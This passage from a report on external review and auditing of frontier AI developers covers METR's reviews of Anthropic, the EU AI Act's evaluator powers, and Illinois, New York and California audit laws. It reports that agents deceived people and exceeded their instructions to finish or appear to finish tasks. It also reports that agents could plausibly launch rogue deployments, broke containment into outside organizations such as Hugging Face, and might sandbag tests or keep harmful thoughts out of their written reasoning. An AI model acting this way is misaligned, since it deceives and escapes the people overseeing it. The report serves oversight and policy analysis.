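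To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could privately contact the volunteers and other employees. By the time of the review, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers. This is mildly reassuring at best.

The written questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded or penalized for its written reasoning may learn to write what looks good, which makes the reasoning worse evidence of what the model intends. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outside questions can therefore lead a developer to correct an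 honest mistake. They would do less against a developer that wanted to mislead, since METR could not verify some of what it received, including Anthropic's estimates of how much computing went into each model.

METR agreed that the risk was low, for all nine routes and for both models. It still had three significant disagreements with the final report:

- Opus 4 might be able to keep simple thoughts about harmful goals out of its written reasoning.
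- Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognize tests had not distorted the results.
- Anthropic had not explained how it worked out how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be.

METR thought none of these changed the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That reason gets weaker with every new model.

Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version of its report. METR saw the text before and after the cuts and could say publicly whether they were justified. It found them small, clearly marked and reasonable, since they mostly protected commercial secrets. METR asked Anthropic to summarize some missing information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. METR also had to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing it, because the two had signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood informally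 that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In the pilot review, the developer wrote the argument and METR criticized it. METR wrote the argument itself for the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

Besides access to their internal models, the companies gave METR non-public information, such as details of how staff used AI agents. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report of more than 300 pages on all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR made public, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, an entry on the link-collection site backlist.

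METR organized the work like a criminal inquiry, around means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the evidence:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, along with information about what agents were doing inside the companies. Agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
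- **Motive.** METR collected incidents from public documents, from its own tests and from private reports by the companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** METR examined the companies' safeguards. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, an early version of the embedded teams that followed that autumn.

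METR put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave or on staged demonstrations of misbehavior, which critics of AI safety research often call contrived.

Its main conclusion was that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

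The second half of that conclusion is reassuring only if the company investigates. It could also soon be out of date, because METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The report covered agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, so it did not assess other risks, such as whether a terrorist could use a public model to make a weapon. Because the company-specific reports are private, customers and lawmakers have less information than the companies do about which of the four was riskiest.

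METR had already criticized testing before release, and it thinks assessing a company periodically is much more promising for risks of this kind than assessing each model when it goes on sale.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues tried to establish how much an outsider should trust reviews like these. They define a frontier AI audit as a check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most model testing doesn't meet this definition because it lacks that access.

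An audit can meet this definition with very different amounts of effort. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how confident the auditor can be and what the auditor has taken on trust:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Deception the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside, with their written reasoning; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment |
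| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; full safety arguments; past incidents; staff from several departments | Long-running concealment, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The full inner workings of every model; training data; any decision or process the auditor chooses; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated schemes, such as collusion among several parties or tampering with hardware before delivery |
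| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independently chosen audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a developer secretly trains an extra model with no safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor accepts the developer's account of its training and would probably never learn of the extra model. An AAL-2 auditor sees some records of computing use, but the developer could leave the secret run out of them. An AAL-3 auditor continuously accounts for the developer's computing and should notice a large run. An AAL-4 auditor should notice even a fairly small one, because the hardware would help confirm what the developer had used it for.

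The lower two levels are mainly for finding mistakes and sloppiness, while the upper two are for cases where the company may be lying. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for an arms-control treaty, for instance if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and neither trusted the other's companies.

Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is still small next to a frontier developer's budget. Technology is a more serious obstacle than money. The researchers expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. If large investments began soon, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for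 the leading companies.

Payment rules also get stricter, and at AAL-3 the auditor's money must come from someone other than the company it audits. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what the company withheld, as financial auditors sometimes do.

These levels measure how well the auditor knows the company, not how well anyone understands the risk. An AAL-4 auditor could confirm that a developer ran every safety test it promised, even if the tests were bad. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants also have an agreed definition of profit, while AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider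 could clearly confirm or refute.

### Where METR's two reviews belong on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count the pilot review among the first AAL-1 audits. That rating seems right, and it isn't flattering, even though three of the paper's authors worked at METR. METR saw some material normally reserved for AAL-2 audits, such as the full safety argument. But it examined two models from one company, relied heavily on Anthropic's own statements, could not verify the computing figures and interviewed one employee. An AAL-2 auditor would interview people across safety, security, policy and product teams and draw its conclusions mainly from evidence it had gathered itself. METR also did less testing than the usual AAL-1 auditor, because it ran no new tests of the model for the review and used its earlier results.

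The Frontier Risk Report came out four months after the scale, so the paper does not rate it. It probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR tested internal models, gathered private incident reports and looked at how the companies used and supervised their agents, so it was much less likely to judge a company safe because one product behaved well. But it still relied on company statements for some of its evidence, such as that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. An AAL-2 auditor should also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the models it examines are the ones in use. METR's summary mentions neither. Covering four companies in one project also left METR less time for each.

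Neither review could have ruled out deliberate deception. That may be tolerable while everyone agrees the risk is low, since a developer then has little to hide. A developer will have the strongest incentive to mislead reviewers when its model is dangerous, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

### When the reviewer disagreed

A developer that disagreed with METR in this period had no legal duty to do anything. METR had access by agreement, the second of the five levels of power, and its freedom to publish was conditional. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March and May 2026 reviews of the company's reports on Claude Opus 4.6. It let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so a veto would have been embarrassing. METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

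In practice Anthropic answered questions and rewrote its reports. METR had 12 issues with the last draft of the pilot report, down from 23 in an earlier version of its review. For the March review, METR sent Anthropic a draft on February 25, 2026, Anthropic returned a revised report within a week, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

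The May review went as far as examining individual survey answers. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees in its survey believed Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with better tools. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic was expected to correct its statement.

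METR's larger objection was to the survey itself, so correcting a sentence did not resolve it. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still been counted as evidence of safety. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. It published its original review beside the updated one and told readers to rely on the original, so the correction did not hide the disagreement.

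By then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months, which METR treated as evidence. In March, METR (2026) had already acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer that needs evidence from public use can't advise on whether to release the model.

None of these reviews is known to have delayed a release, led to a model's withdrawal or changed how a developer deployed one during this period. The closest case concerns training. METR had suggested that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, and in the final review it welcomed steps that Anthropic had proposed for future models, though Anthropic may have planned them anyway. Ordinary model tests have a better record. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its US counterpart found problems before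 release that developers then fixed. Developers can act more easily on a specific fault in an unreleased model than on criticism of an argument about a model already on sale.

METR also never rejected a developer's main conclusion in these reviews, so nobody found out what a company would do if its reviewer thought a model was too dangerous. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed more sharply. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review. Only weeks earlier, it had still held a veto, which it did not use, over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*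 (2026).

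## The European Union's power to appoint outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

METR could only try to persuade Anthropic that its evidence was weak, but in the European Union an outside evaluator can now work for a regulator with much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a developer's model, and can fine a developer that refuses them access. If the results are bad enough, the Commission can order the model off the EU market. The experts have the third level of power, access by law, and the Commission has the fifth. The Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that it had appointed any experts.

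The rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that frontier models easily exceed. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. The duties began in August 2025, a year before enforcement, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land.

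### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a developer with annual worldwide sales of €40 billion releases a model, and academics report that it is unusually good at breaking into power grid control systems.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office, could start the process. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

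Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer, which might include the developer's own hacking tests and records of misuse. It can fine the developer just for an incomplete or misleading answer, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly if the answers don't settle whether the safeguards work, or after an alert from the panel. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. In this case it appoints a security firm and orders the developer to give the firm access. The firm gets around the safeguards within two days and reports this to the Commission.

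The firm's job ends there, and the Commission has to decide whether the report shows a serious systemic risk and what to do about it. It would normally start with a "structured dialogue", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the Commission's powers. The developer might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If the offer is too weak, Article 93 lets the Commission demand better safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

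If the developer ignores the demand, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer the maximum is €1.2 billion. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

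| Step | Work that outside experts can do | Decisions only the Commission can make |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel writes and sends it | Whether to act on it |
| Information (Article 91) | The panel can propose questions or ask for a request | Whether to send a request, and to whom |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Appointed experts test the model and report | Whether to evaluate, who does it and what access to demand |
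| Measures (Article 93) | None | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | None | Whether to fine, and how much |

EU law would probably stop the Commission from delegating the last two steps. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, could delegate clearly defined executive tasks to private bodies but not powers that involve wide discretion. Under that rule, the Commission could have a private body test a model to a written brief, but would have to decide for itself whether the model is dangerous enough to withdraw.

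The arrangement is much like Britain's section 166 reviews of banks, except that in Britain the bank pays for the review and may get to choose the reviewer. Under the AI Act the Commission chooses the expert, so the expert has little to gain by pleasing the developer, at least during that job.

The cap on fines may be a weakness, because a developer that expected a terrible result might prefer the fine to an evaluation. If the developer in the example earns 15% of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing all its models for a year would cost it €6 billion in sales, five times the maximum fine for refusing to let evaluators in. A developer that refused could still lose sales, because in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before any fining proceedings begin, based on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

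### The rules on access and independence

The Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that software developers use to connect to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued in court for years about what that phrase includes. The Commission's draft implementing rules of March 2026 clarified most of this, and the final rules, adopted on July 20, kept the clarification. The Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for all the access that employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it. The rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

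The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, had supported this list in its response to the draft. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gave METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 as an example of testing without such access. METR had limited information about the model and warned that its tests were not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly.

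The Commission may also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this because a developer that can watch the tests could adjust the model to pass them. But developers' monitoring is also one way to notice an agent getting out of a test environment, so an evaluator working without it would need good containment of its own. The rules require experts to have information security protocols but include no specific requirements for containing models.

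The institute also asked for changes, and got only a few of them:

| What the institute wanted | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests | Yes |
| The Commission must dismiss an expert who is no longer independent | It may, but doesn't have to |
| Experts can't join a developer for 12 months afterward | No |
| Published summaries of what evaluations found | No |
| Evaluation time that matches the model's complexity and risk | The Commission sets the time limit case by case |
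| Access to versions of the model without safeguards | Not mentioned, but the general wording on access may cover it |
| Urgent measures that can also begin after proceedings open | No |
| Clear rules on repeated penalties for continuing violations | No |

The lack of any duty to publish matters most for outside evaluators. An appointed expert must keep the developer's confidential information secret, and the Commission doesn't have to release even a summary. METR, by contrast, published its disagreements with Anthropic. An evaluator working for the Commission may therefore see much more than it would under a voluntary agreement but tell the public much less. That is a reasonable trade if the Commission acts on what it learns, but otherwise customers and legislators may never find out that a model did badly.

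Choosing experts is also difficult because the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models mostly gained it by working with the companies the Commission would want them to investigate. The European Commission (2025) barred anyone employed by or under contract with an AI provider from joining the scientific panel. Under the final rules, when the Commission appoints experts to carry out evaluations, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared owners, managers, staff or resources. METR signed agreements with four developers for its Frontier Risk Report, so it might have trouble qualifying.

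Uuk suggested a transition period until August 2028, during which people could move straight from a developer to evaluating models for the Commission, as long as they had cut their current ties. Stricter limits on past relationships would apply after that, when there should be more evaluators to choose from. The Commission did not adopt this proposal, but it is only required to consider past contracts, which leaves it some discretion.

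The Commission can recruit experts through a public call, keep a standing list of them, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most recipients were not already in informal contact with the office, Cornelißen reported, so the first round was partly a way to reach them.

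By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is a public body, and there is no sign that these tests were a formal evaluation under Article 92. The next day, when asked about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

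In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organizations, including Hugging Face. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. The AI Office could ask for more and threaten a fine, whereas METR had to accept OpenAI's limits in the same case.

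Outside experts helped with these requests. The Commission had appointed them to the scientific panel in June, and they contributed questions for both companies after a special meeting on October 9. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. In late November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations. The Commission's account mentions neither a qualified alert nor the appointment of any member to test a model.

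On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A final decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission can open proceedings without evaluating a model first, so the first fine under these rules might involve no outside evaluator.

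The Act's reach is also in dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that an escape during internal testing is exempt. The Commission could reply that a developer's duties to assess risks and secure its models cover such accidents, especially if the same model is later sold in Europe. Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from European customers, would not stop the developer from running it in a laboratory in California.

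The AI Office may need outside evaluators because it is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. This staff may be enough to read documents from 30 companies, but thoroughly testing several frontier models at once would be much harder.

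### Evaluators that developers hire themselves

Most outside testing under the AI Act will probably come from evaluators that developers choose, because of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show compliance another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model. There are two exceptions:

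- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the required risk assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A leading developer should rarely be able to use the exception for similarly safe models, because its new models are usually more capable than its old ones. The exception for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator is more worrying, because a developer that offers poor terms or too little time might truthfully report that no suitable evaluator accepted.

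Under the Code, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the outside evaluator can't block a release. But the developer must send the AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. So even an evaluator whose access depends on the developer's agreement can warn a regulator that has the power to act. METR had no such way to reach a regulator when it tested GPT-4.

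By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed either. The Commission can still fine non-signatories for breaking the Act, but they haven't promised to use outside evaluators.

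The AI Office is working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The system covers evaluators that developers hire, and the workshop invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), expressly left out experts whom the Commission appoints.

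Scores could make the exception for a failed search harder to abuse, since a developer could not easily claim that it found no evaluator if several highly rated ones were available. They would also give the AI Office a good deal of influence over evaluators. An evaluator with a low score might lose most of its European work, even though the office would not formally license anyone.

The same questions arise for embedded evaluators. On November 27 the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about what access and publication rights they should have, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade the evaluators.

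### Certificates for high-risk systems

Private bodies have more formal power in another part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI. These include hiring, credit scoring, some biometric identification, and safety functions in products such as medical devices. For some of these systems, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell them in the EU, which is the fourth level of power, certification with legal effect.

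Notified bodies have a limited role. For most high-risk uses that are not part of a regulated product, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers check their own systems and declare that they comply. The main exception is biometrics, where a developer that has not fully applied the official technical standards must use a notified body. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing checks. For example, if a medical scanner already needs a certificate from a notified body, that body will also have to consider the scanner's AI.

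A notified body can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. It can't fine anyone, because national authorities enforce this part of the Act. The developer usually chooses and pays the notified body. The breast implant maker PIP had the same arrangement with TÜV Rheinland, which failed to detect PIP's fraud.

An amendment to the Act postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

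Even then, a frontier developer won't need a certificate to release a general-purpose model. If a manufacturer builds such a model into a medical scanner, the notified body will have to assess whether the scanner is safe for patients, but not whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

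## US state laws that require or license AI audits, April to September 2026

Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring AI audits. From January 1, 2028, it will require the largest frontier developers to hire and pay an independent auditor to audit them every year, and will give the auditor a legal right to the records it needs. The European Commission, by contrast, can send its own experts to test a model. Virginia and California also passed laws about AI auditors in 2026, but neither state's new laws require any developer to hire one. New York legislators have proposed a stricter version of the Illinois rule.

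None of these laws or bills lets an auditor give a developer orders or impose penalties. In Illinois and under the New York bills, only the state attorney general could seek a fine over an audit, and would have to ask a court for it.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk) and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

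Such a developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. To count, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, avoid misleading statements about these risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls.

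The Illinois Act requires an audit of the developer's compliance, but the auditor doesn't have to test any model. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes the requirement more broadly, calling Illinois the first state to require third-party audits "of AI models". The developer must explain in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. It could apparently comply by disclosing that they were hardly involved. Testing of the kind METR and Apollo Research do therefore remains voluntary.

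The audit is also only as demanding as the developer's own promises. The framework has to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety, and vague promises are easier to keep. An Illinois auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance at a company whose models are dangerous. A developer can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR took on the harder question of whether the company's claims about risk were right.

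The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Since frontier AI has few settled audit standards of its own, these criteria may suit a large accounting firm that has hired some safety specialists better than they suit METR.

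Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its conclusions. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff on the audit. But the developer can replace a strict auditor the next year, or keep a lenient one indefinitely. Even Gujarat's old pollution-audit rules, under which most violations went unreported, required auditors to leave a client after three years.

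The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, which is the third level of power, access by law. The developer may make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or running models. An auditor could argue that a model counts as necessary material, but the developer could dispute that, and the auditor can't sue for access. The attorney general could sue, probably on the ground that the developer had failed to undergo the required audit.

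### After a bad audit in Illinois

Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that a developer released a model without running the biological weapons tests that its framework promised.

The auditor must describe the lapse, explain why it happened and recommend improvements where applicable. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

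DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. But when deciding whether to sue, the attorney general may have only a version that the potential defendant has redacted.

The developer has broken the law, because it must comply with its own framework. The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company covered, whereas the maximum fine in the EU is at least 3%. The Act doesn't require the developer to run the missing tests or withdraw the model.

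The Act's closest requirement to a license is a disclosure statement. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current statement of who owns and runs the company and paid a fee. Filing does not depend on passing an audit, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Private lawsuits may worry developers more than these fines. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but it leaves other legal rights intact, so an injured person could bring an ordinary negligence claim and try to use the audit as evidence. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and could be used in litigation, and suggests they review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. These legal risks make a critical audit more damaging to the developer, which helps deterrence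 but also gives the developer another reason to hire an auditor who won't write much down.

An auditor who thinks a developer is about to do something dangerous has no clear way to warn the state. The Act protects employees who work on safety incidents when they report a danger to the attorney general, but it doesn't mention auditors. The developer may also require auditors to keep what they learn confidential.

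The first public audit reports under the Illinois Act may well not appear until late 2028 or 2029. A developer's duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have little to review at first. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. By the time the first reports appear, a federal law might have overridden the Act. Even if none has, a developer can comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated, if that standard requires equivalent audits.

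### New York's proposal

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, requires developers to publish frameworks but does not require audits. Two matching bills would add an audit requirement. Senator Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on May 15, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed on July 29. Both went to committee.

The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, which the bills call a third party verifier, and the maximum fines match those in Illinois. But the bills would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois law:

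- The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary of its findings, within 60 days of finishing.
- The attorney general and the state office in charge could inspect the unredacted report on request.
- The verifier would judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials matched the findings.
- The verifier would also say where a framework was too unclear to check.
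- A developer that broke any of the verification rules, including those on access, could be fined for it. In Illinois the attorney general would have to argue that refusing access meant there had been no proper audit.

The state office would have until July 2028 to write more detailed rules, including rules on how much access a verifier should get. From January 2029, developers could hire only verifiers that the office had accredited. The office could revoke an accreditation, and could bar a verifier's employees from joining a developer for some time after they leave.

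Accreditation would give the state a say in who does the audits, which Illinois lacks. But if the office accredited only one or two organizations, revoking a verifier's accreditation could leave a developer with no lawful way to get its yearly report. The bills don't say what should happen in that case, and the office might tolerate a mediocre verifier to avoid it.

The bills would take effect 30 days after they become law or 30 days after the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, whichever is later. Their audit requirement could therefore begin almost a year before Illinois's.

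### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on September 9. The new requirements apply to auditors. SB 813 states explicitly that it does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit before developing or running an AI system, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

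SB 813 grew out of Fathom's plan for private certifiers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will designate IVOs and when it will suspend them. An applicant must show that it has the expertise to assess AI risks and describe the methods it would use. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result, and those companies must have no control over its conclusions. Every year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

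CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive drafts, shows that legislators removed the certification of models as well as the liability shield. All that remains of the shield is a provision that makes an audit done to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A judge might well have considered such an audit anyway, so the provision hardly amounts to certification with legal effect.

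The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying a fee and submitting its contact details, any accreditations, and a description of its services and procedures. The state doesn't test the auditor's competence, and the registry must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

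The rules of conduct are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't review its own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Its staff can't seek work with the client during the audit. They can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, though an earlier draft of the law would have made them wait 12 months.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor to list what it couldn't assess and any material gaps in its access, though it doesn't give the auditor a right to see anything. The list would help the public see when a developer had withheld something, but the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

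Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. The state accountancy board investigates licensed accountants instead.

METR and similar groups could eventually have to join the registry. California law requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, and checking whether a developer has done so might count as a covered AI audit. Testing only what a model can do probably wouldn't count.

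### Why California regulated auditors first

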